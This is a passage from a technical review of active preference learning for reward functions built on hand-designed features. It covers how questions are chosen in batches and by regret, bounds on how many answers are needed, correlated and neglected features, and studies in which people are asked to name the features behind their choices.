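They therefore chose questions in batches of ten. The algorithm generates 500,000 random pairs of trajectories once, before the first question. For each batch, it scores all of them, keeps the 200 best, and selects ten. The wait in driving falls to about 5.5 seconds per question, or some 14 minutes for 150 questions. Biyik and colleagues repeated the timings in 2024, using information gain:

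| Task | One at a time, 2018 | In batches, 2018 | One at a time, 2024 | In batches, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 79.2 s | 5.3–5.7 s | 36.4 s | about 3 s |
| Tosser | 149.3 s | 3.8–4.3 s | 46.2 s | about 3 s |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 s | 4.1–4.2 s | 69.4 s | about 3 s |
| Swimmer | 188.9 s | 3.8–4.1 s | 146.3 s | about 3 s |

Batching accounts for only part of the time saved. The slower method also searched a continuous space of controls for every question, while the batch method chose from pairs prepared in advance. Both papers acknowledge this difference but argue that the slower method would still have to redo its sampling and scoring after every answer.

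The ten highest-scoring questions tend to be near-copies of one another, so the batch has to be chosen for variety as well as informativeness. There are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from 200, too many to compare, so the 2018 paper uses shortcuts that measure how different two questions are by the ordinary distance between their ψ vectors. Its best method, successive elimination, finds the two closest questions, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.

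The 2024 paper adds a method based on determinantal point processes, probability distributions that favour varied sets. Each question has a score q, and the similarity of two questions is S = exp(−‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing a particular pair of questions is proportional to

q₁²q₂²(1 − S²).

If the two ψ vectors are identical, S is 1 and the probability is zero. If they are far apart, S is close to 0 and only the scores matter. For larger batches, the probability depends on a determinant, a number computed from the whole table of scores and similarities. The algorithm builds the batch by repeatedly adding the question that increases the determinant most. With 100 simulated people per task, this method beat all the others in every task except Lunar Lander, where successive elimination was best.

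Swapping the two trajectories in a question turns ψ into −ψ but leaves the question the same. ψ and −ψ can still be far apart under the distance measure, so a batch can include both versions of the question.

With batching, the algorithm also chooses all ten questions before it has any of their answers. The 2018 guarantee is based on the worst case, in which only one question in each batch is useful, so it multiplies the number of questions by the batch size. In practice the loss is much smaller. On Lunar Lander and Tosser, the batch methods even learned better than the slower method, because choosing from a prepared list avoided the failures of hill-climbing.

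### Choosing by regret

A user cares about how the car drives, not directly about its weights. Many different weights can produce the same best drive, so an algorithm can waste questions on telling apart weights that lead to the same behaviour. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) presents a rule for selecting questions that is designed to address this problem.

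Suppose drives A and B from the earlier example are the only ones available. The candidate who cares only about distance and the candidate who cares about both speed and distance would both choose B. The car would drive the same way for either, so the learner doesn't need to find out which is right. The speed-only candidate would choose A. By that candidate's weights, A earns 0.9 and B earns 0.5, so giving this person B would lose 44 per cent of the achievable reward. This proportion is called the regret. The regret from giving A to the distance-only candidate would be 75 per cent.

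The rule adds the two regrets and multiplies the sum by both candidates' probabilities. With three equally likely candidates, the score is (0.44 + 0.75) × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.13. The algorithm then shows the person the best drives for the pair of candidates with the highest score. Two candidates with the same best drive score zero, so the rule never prefers an identical pair while choosing the wrong candidate could still lead to a worse drive.

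Wilde and colleagues compared regret with information gain over ten questions, each with 200 simulated people. They measured path error, which is how far the learned behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour under the true weights.

- **Driver, four features:** Information gain learned the weights more accurately, but the two rules produced equally good driving.
- **Extended Driver, with several more features:** After eight questions, the typical path error under regret was close to zero. Under information gain it was still about 0.05 after ten, and a quarter of the trials had errors of up to 0.2 or more.
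- **A mobile robot, 19 features:** Regret found the right path in nearly all trials after five questions. Information gain reached a median error of zero after eight, but its average error was still about 0.15.

Choosing questions by regret also made them easier. In Driver, the simulated people had a 94 per cent chance of answering correctly, compared with 84 per cent under information gain. Two drives with high regret differ a lot in reward, so people are less likely to confuse them, even though the regret rule has no term for easiness.

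The same experiments cast doubt on the alignment score. Wilde and colleagues took weights with known errors in one driving scene and measured how well the car drove in five others. The path error in the first scene predicted the path error in the new ones well, with a correlation of 0.92. For an error based on the alignment score, the correlation was only 0.28. Studies that report only alignment, as most of the simulations described so far do, may therefore overstate or understate differences in behaviour. (Neither measure predicted anything for the mobile robot, whose features each described one area of a map. A trip through one part of the building gave little information about the others.)

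*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) makes the same criticism of rules that choose questions only to reduce uncertainty about the weights. However, choosing questions by regret requires a planner that can find a near-optimal drive for any w, and Wilde and colleagues tested this approach only on simulated people.

### Should the questions look realistic?

Information gain favours a long ψ, which means a pair of trajectories that differ greatly on some feature, but trajectories with extreme feature values are rarely good driving. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* shows a question that information gain produced in the Driver simulator. The car crashes into the other vehicle repeatedly in the first option, and leaves the road and drives backwards in the second.

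The paper accepts that this question is informative about collisions and lane keeping, but wants drives that reveal what people actually intend. It therefore shows only drives that are optimal for some plausible w. From the posterior sample, the algorithm picks the two weight vectors that maximise

p(w₁)p(w₂) + μ‖w₁ − w₂‖,

and then computes the best drive for each. The product favours weights that fit the answers so far. The distance between the vectors helps to make the two drives distinguishable, and μ sets the balance. *APReL* traces the approach to earlier work in which Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer were trying to avoid the near-identical options that volume removal produces.

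An optimised drive is realistic only if the weights are sensible. If the weights reward collisions, the optimal drive is a crash, and Wilde and colleagues note that some of their random weights rewarded the car for not following the road. The nonnegative weights in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* avoid this problem.

Some bad drives are worth keeping in the questions. Biyik and colleagues point out that an algorithm can learn the true reward from comparisons of poor trajectories alone, if those trajectories cover the feature space well. Bad drives can also reveal real differences between people. The 2018 participant who would rather crash than leave the road might never have shown that preference when comparing two competent drives.

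Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, make a broader case for showing failures. They compared human judgements with the scores that three reward models gave to videos of robots. The models ranked pairs of pick-and-place attempts as people did 72 to 77 per cent of the time. For tool use, agreement fell to between 52 and 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The models gave high scores to behaviour that people rejected, such as knocking a lid into a bowl while putting it down. Tian and colleagues blame training data that consist mostly of successes. Showing one of the models videos of real failures raised its accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for the failures raised it by about 10 per cent on the hardest ones. Written descriptions of the failures hardly helped.

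This evidence applies only partly to hand-designed features. A video model has to learn what a collision looks like, whereas the engineer's formula already measures how close the cars are. The answers only have to establish how much collisions matter compared with the other features. That requires some variation in the collision feature, but not a large number of example crashes.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses no real trajectories. Its method, EARS, generates lists of feature totals by drawing each total at random from a plausible range for that feature, and a person chooses the better of two lists. In a pandemic, for example, the choice might be between a strict lockdown with few critical cases and a looser one with more. To keep the questions manageable, the two lists differ in at most two features. Many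 of the combinations could never occur, but this doesn't affect the Bayesian update or any score that depends only on ψ.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, using a known reward function to generate the answers. They compared it with two methods that learned from real trajectories. EARS needed far fewer answers than one and no more than the other. The comparison somewhat favours EARS, because it fitted a weighted sum of a few features while the other methods trained neural networks.

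Answers computed by a formula can't show whether realism matters, because a formula can compare two impossible pandemics as easily as two realistic ones. A person may be confused by the impossible ones, or may judge them by something that isn't on the list of features. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the question of realism to a future study with experts in each field. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* asked people its realistic questions, but didn't ask them unrealistic ones for comparison.

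## When do hand-designed features make a few answers enough?

A few dozen answers can be enough if the features meet five conditions: they are few in number, they cover what the person cares about, they vary independently across the trajectories the learner can show, their scale suits the answer model, and the person notices them when answering. Most of the simulations described so far meet all five automatically, because the simulated person scores each trajectory with the learner's own features and formula. Evidence on each condition therefore comes mainly from statistical theory and a few studies that relax one of the conditions.

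### The smallest possible number of answers

A choice between two trajectories gives the learner at most one bit of information, so ten answers can lead it to at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different estimates of w. The estimate is guaranteed to be close to the true w only if there are enough possible estimates to cover every direction in which w could point.

An alignment score of 0.95 allows an angle of about 18 degrees between the learned and the true weights. The possible directions form the surface of a sphere, and each estimate is good enough for a round cap that extends 18 degrees from it on all sides. With 4 features, the cap covers about 1/150 of the surface. The learner needs at least 150 possible estimates, which takes log₂ 150, or 7.2 bits. With 30 features, a cap of the same angle covers only about one part in 6 × 10¹⁵, and the minimum rises to 52 bits. Each extra feature adds roughly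 1.7 bits. (An engineer who fixes the signs of all 30 weights in advance saves one bit per feature, which leaves 22.)

### Why real people need more

Someone who sometimes picks the worse option gives less than one bit per answer. If a person picks the better trajectory with probability p, the answer carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H is the entropy used in the information-gain rule. That is 0.71 bits for someone who is right 95 per cent of the time, 0.28 bits at 80 per cent and 0.07 bits at 65 per cent. Dividing the minimum by these figures gives the fewest answers that could reach an alignment of 0.95:

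| Features | Minimum bits | Right 95% of the time | Right 80% | Right 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.2 | 10 | 26 | 110 |
| 6 | 10.9 | 15 | 39 | 165 |
| 10 | 18.0 | 25 | 65 | 273 |
| 30 | 52.4 | 73 | 188 | 795 |

The table assumes that people are equally reliable on every question. But information gain favours options with equal reward under the current estimate, as *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out, so the questions get harder as the estimate of w improves. With four normalised features, ψ typically has a length of about 2.8. Once the learner knows w to within 18 degrees, the options in a question that splits the remaining region differ in reward by at most 0.31 × 2.8, or 0.88. For that gap, the model predicts that the person will be right at most 71 per cent of the time.

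In the 2018 user study, the car drove sensibly after about 70 answers, roughly ten times the one-bit minimum for four features. That number falls between the 80 and 65 per cent columns, although the study judged behaviour, not alignment. According to the Stanford slides, the simulated car drove erratically before any answers, followed its lane after 30, and avoided collisions after 70. In their simulations, Biyik and colleagues allowed 60 questions for tasks with three or four features and 90 for Lunar Lander, because its six features made it harder to learn.

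### How fast the error falls

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved an upper limit on the error for a given number of answers. Their result concerns the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make the observed answers most probable. When the questions test every direction of w, the error after n answers is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

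C·√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where C is a constant and γ depends on scale. The error therefore shrinks roughly as √(d/n). Halving it takes four times as many answers, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many answers for the same error.

The proof assumes that the features are known and fixed, that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, and that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that the feature vector has length at most L and the weight vector has length at most B. The error is the typical mistake in predicting the reward gap between two options, averaged over the pairs the person compared, so the learned reward can still be badly wrong about a trade-off that no question tested.

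The scale of the features affects the guarantee through γ = 1/(2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)), which equals p(1 − p) for a question with a reward gap of LB. Raising LB from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of answers in the guarantee by about 875. This is a worst case, in which every answer is nearly certain in advance. Features on too small a scale cause the opposite problem by making the predicted answers too uncertain. In the earlier question about drives A and B, no allowed w predicted the answer with more than 67 per cent confidence. Each such answer therefore gives the learner less than 0.09 bits of information, so it learns slowly even from a person who never makes a mistake.

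Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, measured only the error in the direction of w. They assumed random questions whose feature differences are independent and normally distributed, so some questions are always close. In their model, a number β multiplies the reward gap, and a larger β means a more decisive person. The target error ε is the distance between the learned and true weight vectors, both of length 1. An alignment of 0.95 corresponds to an ε of 0.32, and 0.99 to 0.14. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of answers needed is:

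| Person | Answers needed | For alignment 0.95 | For alignment 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive (β below 1) | d/(β²ε²) | 10d/β² | 50d/β² |
| Moderately decisive (β from 1 to 1/ε) | d/(βε²) | 10d/β | 50d/β |
| Very decisive (β above 1/ε) | d/ε | 3.2d | 7.1d |

The formulas leave out constants, so they show how the number of answers needed changes but can't predict an exact count. For an indecisive person, halving β quadruples the number needed. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 takes five times as many answers from an indecisive person, but only about twice as many from a very decisive one.

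Active querying can't remove the effect of noisy answers. If a person never errs, well-chosen questions keep halving the remaining region, so the number of answers needed to reach error ε grows only with log(1/ε). If the person's answers are noisy, the information from one comparison is p(1 − p)ψψᵀ, the d-by-d Fisher information matrix given in the Stanford slides. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4 and ψ has a limited length, the total information grows at most in proportion to the number of answers, n. In the long run, better questions lower the error by a constant factor, but it still falls no faster than 1/√n.

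### A long list of which only a few matter

A short list of features requires fewer answers, but a long one is more likely to include what the person cares about. If the list leaves out something important, the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, and the guarantees above no longer apply.

An engineer can ease this conflict by writing a long list of features and letting the learner find the few that matter. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, give the example of a smartphone buyer who looks mainly at price, camera and interface among a phone's many attributes. They proved that if only k of the d features have nonzero weights, the best achievable squared error falls from the order of d/n to k·log(d/k)/n. With 4 relevant features out of 30, the numerator falls from 30 to about 8. The counting argument gives a similar reduction,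 from 52 bits to about 22: about 15 to identify which 4 of the 30 features matter and another 7 to learn their weights.

The estimator that achieves this rate has to fit every possible subset of features, and even choosing 4 features from 30 gives 27,405 subsets. The practical alternative adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes small weights to zero. Yao and colleagues proved that this method comes close to the best rate if the feature differences between the compared options satisfy a further condition. Without that condition, the rate they guarantee is slower. Their theory takes the questions as given, so it doesn't show how much further active querying would reduce the number of answers needed.

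Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, tried a long list on a simulated fast jet. They consulted engineers with experience in aerospace simulation and control to define 30 features that would serve three tasks without being tailored to any one of them. The features included distance to a second aircraft, altitude, roll angle, g-force and engine thrust. A hidden formula stood in for the pilot and answered the questions:

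| Task | Features in the hidden formula | Regret with a reward tree | Regret with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow: turn onto another jet's straight path and stay on it | 3 | 0.120 | 0.000 |
| Chase: pursue an erratic jet without flying too low | 4 | 0.040 | −0.030 |
| Land: make a safe approach to a runway | 13 | 0.050 | 0.014 |

Regret here is 0 if the agent flies as well as one trained directly on the hidden formula, and 1 if it flies no better than at random. The figures are medians over ten runs. (Negative values mean that the learned reward was slightly easier to train on than the true one.)

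Neither model was a weighted sum. A reward tree sorts each moment of flight by threshold rules, such as whether the altitude is below 50, and gives each group of moments its own reward. The trees usually ended up with around 20 groups, and choosing the rules also selected the features. The trees did worst on Follow, whose hidden formula is a weighted sum of three features, probably because a tree can only approximate a sloping function in steps.

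The runs in the table used 1,000 answers each, and performance held up fairly well with 250. It also held up with error rates of up to about 20 per cent. Even the smaller runs used hundreds of answers rather than dozens, but Bewley and colleagues chose the comparisons at random and suggest that active querying might find finer distinctions more efficiently. The experiment doesn't test whether the 30 features cover what pilots value, because the hidden formulas used only quantities from the list.

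### Features that move together

Each answer adds Fisher information only along its own ψ. If two features always rise and fall by the same amount, every ψ has equal entries for them, and we can learn only the sum of their weights from the answers. A flight's duration and path length might come close to this. If the two features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, learning the difference between their weights takes about ten times as many answers as it would if they were independent.

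This does no harm as long as the features also vary together wherever the robot uses the reward, but a planner may find a trajectory where they do not. Zhu and colleagues constructed a four-option case in which choosing the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner has. Their remedy is a pessimistic estimate that lowers the reward of options whose features the comparisons covered poorly. For active learning, they suggest comparing pairs whose ψ points in a direction that earlier questions have hardly covered.

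The learner can only do this if such pairs exist and it can find them. According to *CRED*, generating pairs that score well under the chosen selection rule is a major challenge for active preference learning. An engineer can help by checking how features correlate across the stock of trajectories before the first question.

### What the person notices

The answer model assumes that a person weighs every feature. Someone with w = (0.6, 0.8) cares about both speed and distance. If they attend to both when comparing drives A and B, the model predicts that they will pick the slower, safer B 56 per cent of the time, but if they notice only speed, they will pick A 56 per cent of the time. Asking more such questions won't correct this error, because the learner grows steadily more confident that distance doesn't matter.

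*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses the problem by telling people what to look at. Its robot arm starts from imperfect demonstrations, in which the teacher neglected some features. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the neglected ones, and pushes the weights of features that seem irrelevant towards zero. Before each question, it can also name the neglected feature and ask the person to focus on it.

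In simulation, correcting the starting beliefs improved the learned reward by 13 per cent after five questions and 11 per cent after ten. In the user study, 12 participants judged how a simulated arm carried a cup of coffee. Each answered ten questions per task, with and without the corrected beliefs and with and without the named feature. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload.

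This is good evidence that attention matters, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers told participants all four goals in advance and scored the learned reward against a fixed formula rather than each participant's own wishes. The robot also had the correct list of neglected features, which it would normally have to infer.

If directing attention to a named feature makes people judge only that feature, their answers no longer show how they would trade it off against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of the explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and another liked balancing them personally. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as learning proceeds, but haven't tested this.

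### Why few features also save computation

The learner has to sample the posterior again after every answer or batch, which takes little computation when each sample is only a few numbers. The posterior also has a single peak, because under a linear reward the logarithm of each answer's probability is a concave function of w, and a sum of concave functions is concave. The random walk that draws the samples therefore can't get stuck on a minor peak.

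Some selection rules don't need samples. The Stanford slides approximate the posterior by a bell-shaped distribution with covariance matrix Σ and score a question by log(1 + p(1 − p)ψᵀΣψ). Σ has 16 entries for four features, but it would have ten billion for a neural network with 100,000 parameters.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a way to recover some of this advantage for neural networks. The algorithm trains a network on a first set of answers and records how its parameters change. It then finds the few directions that account for most of the change and uses a Kalman filter (a standard method for updating a bell-shaped estimate) to track uncertainty only along those directions. The method needs labelled comparisons before it can construct this small space, which hand-designed features provide from the start.

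### Learning only what the behaviour depends on

The regret rule needs fewer answers because it ignores differences between weights that lead to the same behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea by letting the designer choose a measure of how alike two rewards are in their effects. One measure compares how the rewards rank a set of trajectories, and another compares the answers they predict to a set of questions. For each candidate question, the algorithm uses the chosen measure to estimate the expected similarity of two weight vectors drawn from the posterior after the answer. It then asks the question with the highest expected similarity.

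Unlike the regret rule, this method doesn't need the best trajectory for every possible w. The designer can also take the comparison set from the place where the robot will work, while the person answers questions about somewhere easier. Ellis and colleagues tested such transfers in three settings:

- **Artificial data with 15 features:** The learner asked about trajectories with normally distributed features. In the target setting, ten of the features instead took values close to −1 or 1.
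- **A feeding robot:** The learner asked about one model of robot arm, a Sawyer, and had to learn where a different model, a Jaco, should hold the spoon. The unknowns were the coordinates of the goal, so this reward was not a weighted sum.
- **Reddit comments:** The learner asked about posts on veterinary advice and applied the reward to posts on philosophy. It used 11 features, including sentiment, offensiveness and several readability scores.

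The new rules beat information gain in all three settings, by up to 85 per cent. On Reddit, the rule based on predicted answers did best even when the learned reward was tested on how well it ranked comments. Five of the Reddit features are readability formulas, which depend on much the same properties of words and sentences. Information gain may have selected questions that separate weights which hardly affect the ranking, although Ellis and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

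All the answers came from simulated people, who agreed with the true reward about 95 per cent of the time. Transfer also depends on each feature meaning the same thing in both domains. A readability score can be computed for any text, but it may predict good writing less well in philosophy than in advice about a sick dog.

### Can people read the learned reward?

Named features make a reward easier to inspect. After the 2018 driving study, Bıyık and Sadigh could identify the two participants with unusual views on collisions by looking at the learned weights. With a neural network, they would have had to infer those views from its behaviour.

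Bewley and colleagues examined their best tree for the Chase task in detail. It had learned to give low reward for flying below an altitude of 50, and they could trace this to 49 individual comparisons. They could also see that it had missed the ideal distance of 20 from the other jet, since its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, and that it used some features that weren't in the hidden formula. But this was only one tree, and they had built the method and already knew the right answer. They didn't test whether pilots or engineers could find such faults.

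People who can read the weights can still fail to predict behaviour. The practitioners in Muslimani and colleagues' study could see all eight of Lunar Lander's weights and still often chose badly. There is better evidence that feature names help people answer questions. In Merker and colleagues' study, participants who knew which feature the robot was unsure about understood the purpose of its questions significantly better, but didn't feel significantly better able to express what it needed to learn.

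## What more can people be asked when the features have names?

Engineers can usually put hand-designed features into words, such as speed or distance to the nearest car, so a robot can mention them in its questions. It can ask which trajectory is better and also which feature decided the person's choice, or it can tell the person which feature to watch. The answer to a plain comparison carries at most one bit of information, and these additions are meant to get more from the same pair of trajectories. They all rely on the person's reasons being among the features the engineer chose.

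### "Which feature is most responsible?"

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) added a second question to each comparison. After choosing between two drives, the person names the feature most responsible for their preference. With seven features, there are 14 possible combinations of choice and feature, which raises the maximum information from each comparison from 1 bit to 3.8 bits.

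The model for the second answer has the same form as the one for comparisons. Each feature gets a strength that depends on its weight and on how much the drives differ on it:

P(person names f) = exp(β w_f |ψ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β wᵢ |ψᵢ|).

Here ψ_f is the difference between the two drives on feature f, and β sets how reliably the person names the right feature. In the model, the two answers are independent once w is known, so a person can pick the wrong drive and still name the right feature.

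In the earlier question about drives A and B, A was faster by 0.4 and B kept a greater distance by 0.6. After the person picked B, the probabilities were 0.25 for the candidate who cares about speed, 0.35 for the one who cares about both features, and 0.40 for the one who cares about distance. If the person also names distance as the reason, and β is 1, these become 0.18, 0.35 and 0.47. A second, independent answer to the same comparison would have had the same effect, because both answers depend on whether 0.6w₂ exceeds 0.4w₁.

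A person's reason for their choice adds information when the features favor the same option. If one drive is faster and also keeps a safer distance, anyone who likes speed and distance will tend to pick it, so the choice reveals little about how they trade one off against the other, but their reason still can. With seven features, the reason also gives information about one specific weight, whereas a comparison reflects several weights combined.

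The printed formula gives the wrong probabilities for features that people dislike. Suppose the engineer measures closeness to other cars instead of distance, so that the weight changes from 0.8 to −0.8. The model predicts that a person who cares about both features will name closeness only 33 per cent of the time, when the figure should still be 56. Using the absolute value of the whole product, |w_f ψ_f|, fixes this, as Basu and colleagues do in their formula for estimating β. Basu's doctoral thesis, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (2019), repeats the signed version.

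### Testing the extra question

The seven features covered distance to the lane centre, distance to the road edge, heading, distance to other cars, speed, a preference for the right-hand lane, and reversing. Basu's thesis points out a flaw in the road-edge feature. It was a bell curve centred on the edge and fell off equally on both sides, so a car far off the road scored as well on it as one safely inside.

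Basu and colleagues simulated people with 20 different sets of true weights. The algorithm used volume removal over both parts of the answer to choose up to 40 questions from a pool of 7,000. Adding the feature question brought the learned weights closer to the true ones and lowered regret, both with error-free answers and with noisy ones. As the simulated people named features more randomly, performance fell towards that of comparisons alone.

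In a pilot with a few real people, the comparisons also became more reliable. The estimated β for comparisons was 1.6 when people only compared drives and 5.65 when they also named a feature. If two drives differ by 0.5 in reward, that raises the chance of choosing the better one from 69 to 94 per cent. The extra question may have made people look more carefully, or the algorithm may have picked easier pairs, since it favoured drives that differed on very few features. The noisy simulations gave the two methods different error rates to match the pilot, so they can't show how much the feature answers contributed by themselves.

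People don't always know which feature decided their choice, so Basu and colleagues also tried an "I don't know" option. A simulated person chose it when the formula gave every feature a probability within 0.066 of one-seventh, and the algorithm then learned from the comparison alone. In a test with one set of true weights, the option raised the probability assigned to weights close to the true ones (a cosine above 0.9) from 0.6 to at least 0.8 after 40 questions.

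However, the figure dropped to 0.23 when the algorithm also allowed for "I don't know" in choosing its questions. This surprised Basu and colleagues, who suspected that the volume-removal rule was the cause. That rule favours questions whose answers are evenly spread, even when the spread comes from the person's indecision, so it may have selected questions that people could barely answer.

The user study had ten participants, all students with at least a year's driving experience. Each answered 20 questions of each kind and then compared the two learned driving styles in ten new scenes. They chose the style learned with feature questions 74 per cent of the time, and rated it significantly higher for matching what they wanted and for combining safety with efficiency. They found the feature questions useful, rating them 5.8 out of 7 on average. But the study matched only the number of questions,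 and participants gave up to twice as many answers with the feature questions, so it doesn't show whether 40 plain comparisons would have done as well.

### Learning from what people leave out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also draw conclusions from the features that people don't mention. In their main task, a person chooses the tastier of two mushrooms and describes which features mattered. If the description mentions only colour, the algorithm assumes that the other features made no difference to this choice. It swaps the values of one or more of these features between the two mushrooms and records the same preference for the new pair. Five unmentioned features allow 31 combinations of swaps, so one answer can yield 32 preferences, including the original.

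Swapping a feature reverses the sign of its entry in ψ. The data then contain the same preference with both signs for that entry, which pushes the feature's weight towards zero.

This can go wrong when several small reasons add up. Suppose one mushroom wins by 3 points on colour and by 2 points each on size and smell, and the person mentions only colour. Swapping the two mushrooms' sizes and smells turns the first one's 7-point lead into a 1-point deficit, but the algorithm still records it as the winner.

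Peng and colleagues' method also asks about features one at a time, for example whether the person prefers the colour of mushroom A or B. It fits the reward to both kinds of answer by minimising

(1 − β) × error on whole mushrooms + β × error on single features,

where β is now just a balance between the two, and 0.5 worked best.

In simulations with six features, the full method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than plain preference learning or either addition alone. The gain was largest when only one feature mattered. The method also beat plain comparisons on a flight-booking task with 20 reward functions and eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. The comparisons were simulated, but the descriptions came from real people, and GPT-4 identified which features they referred to.

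Peng and colleagues then asked 36 people 30 questions each, with 12 people for each type of question. The results were similar to those of the simulations. People who judged every feature separately found the task harder, slower and more frustrating than people who only compared mushrooms. Those who judged every feature and also described what mattered reported no significant increase in difficulty or frustration. It's odd that doing more would feel easier, and with 12 people per group, this could be chance.

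Peng and colleagues also gave participants the reward functions and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score. The results show that people can pass on reasons they have been given, which is easier than working out their own.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) tests how much reasons add. Nayak and colleagues collected 350 comparisons of routes around obstacles, in which people also ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They trained a small neural network to predict both the choices and the reasons from hand-designed features. They then trained robots on the learned rewards, at two strengths, and asked three judges to compare the robots' paths without knowing which method had produced them.

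| What the network learned from | Judges' preference rate, weaker reward | Judges' preference rate, stronger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Choices, with a penalty on large or jumpy rewards | 68% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 67% | 80% |

The reasons helped a great deal compared with choices alone, but a standard penalty helped at least as much and required no extra answers. Once the penalty was in place, the reasons made no clear difference to the judges. They may have helped mainly by restraining a flexible network, and a weighted sum of a few features needs much less restraint.

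### Finding what a person forgot to teach

A robot can also use feature names to ask about gaps in earlier teaching. Someone showing an arm how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let its distance from a laptop vary. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own level of attention, βᵢ. The probability of a demonstration ξ is then proportional to

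exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(ξ)).

Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the demonstrations. If it is close to zero, the person may not care about the feature (wᵢ = 0) or may not have attended to it (βᵢ = 0). More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations.

The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. A feature that the teacher controls carefully takes similar values every time, while a neglected one varies widely. To judge what counts as wide, the robot simulates behaviour that optimises each feature and behaviour that ignores it. It then picks the set of neglected features that best explains the observed variation. Irrelevant features vary widely too, so a language model filters them out. (One weakness is that a feature may stay constant only because the scene never put it to the test, and it could then pass as well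 taught.)

When the robot finds a neglected feature, it names the feature and asks for new demonstrations. Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people and a real arm, measuring reward on a scale where 1 is the full range. New demonstrations raised the learned reward by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and lowered it by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance. Showing people the robot's current behaviour first didn't help either.

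### From demonstrations to comparisons

Asking for more demonstrations returns the work to somebody who has already struggled with it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues therefore replace them with comparisons. The robot approximates what it learned from the first demonstrations by a bell-shaped distribution over w, and then edits that distribution for each group of features:

| Features | Centre of the new prior | Spread of the new prior |
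|---|---|---|
| Well taught | the estimate from the demonstrations | the spread from the demonstrations |
| Poorly taught | no preferred value | flat |
| Irrelevant | zero | narrow |

To find the irrelevant features, the robot queries GPT-5.2 ten times on whether each feature matters for the task and takes the majority answer. It then sets the precision (one divided by the variance) of the prior on each irrelevant feature's weight to c·τ, where c is the share of answers that marked the feature irrelevant and τ is the median precision of the well-taught weights.

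Disagreement among the language model's votes is meant to loosen the prior, but it has little effect. If τ is 100, a unanimous vote gives a standard deviation of 0.10, and a vote of six to four gives 0.13. When a narrow majority wrongly rejects a weight, the prior therefore keeps it almost as close to zero as a unanimous vote would.

With the edited prior, most of the uncertainty is in the poorly taught weights. The selection rule, which is based on information gain, then tends to choose pairs that differ on the corresponding features, so it doesn't need to be changed.

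The gain over standard active learning after five questions averaged 13.0 per cent across 20 combinations of scenes and neglected features. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in a scene where a robot arm carried a sharp utensil past a person. The features neglected in the demonstrations were the distance to the person and whether the tip pointed at them.

Much of the improvement came from discarding the misleading evidence about neglected features. Shrinking only the irrelevant weights helped less, and the bell-shaped approximation without any edits did worse than standard active learning. The edits also did harm when the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, because it discarded good information and needed more answers to recover it.

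### When naming a feature hurts

When the robot also names a neglected feature, it assumes the person judges by that feature alone, and sets β to zero for all the others. If the demonstrations neglected only one feature, each answer directly shows only whether the person wants more or less of it. The robot has to infer the weight's size from how consistent the answers are.

As answers accumulate, the estimated weight on the named feature grows. The length of w can't exceed 1, so the well-learned weights shrink, although no answer has tested the balance between them and the named feature's weight. This explains the late decline in the simulations with one neglected feature. With two neglected features, naming them made little difference.

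Naming features without first correcting the prior was worse still. In all four simulated settings, its performance levelled off below that of standard active learning, even though the robot always named the right features. The focused answers gave no direct evidence about irrelevant features either, so those features kept the false weights they had received from the demonstrations.

In the user study, the edited prior and the named feature helped about equally. Naming the feature lowered reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, though participants didn't significantly prefer it when they ranked the methods.

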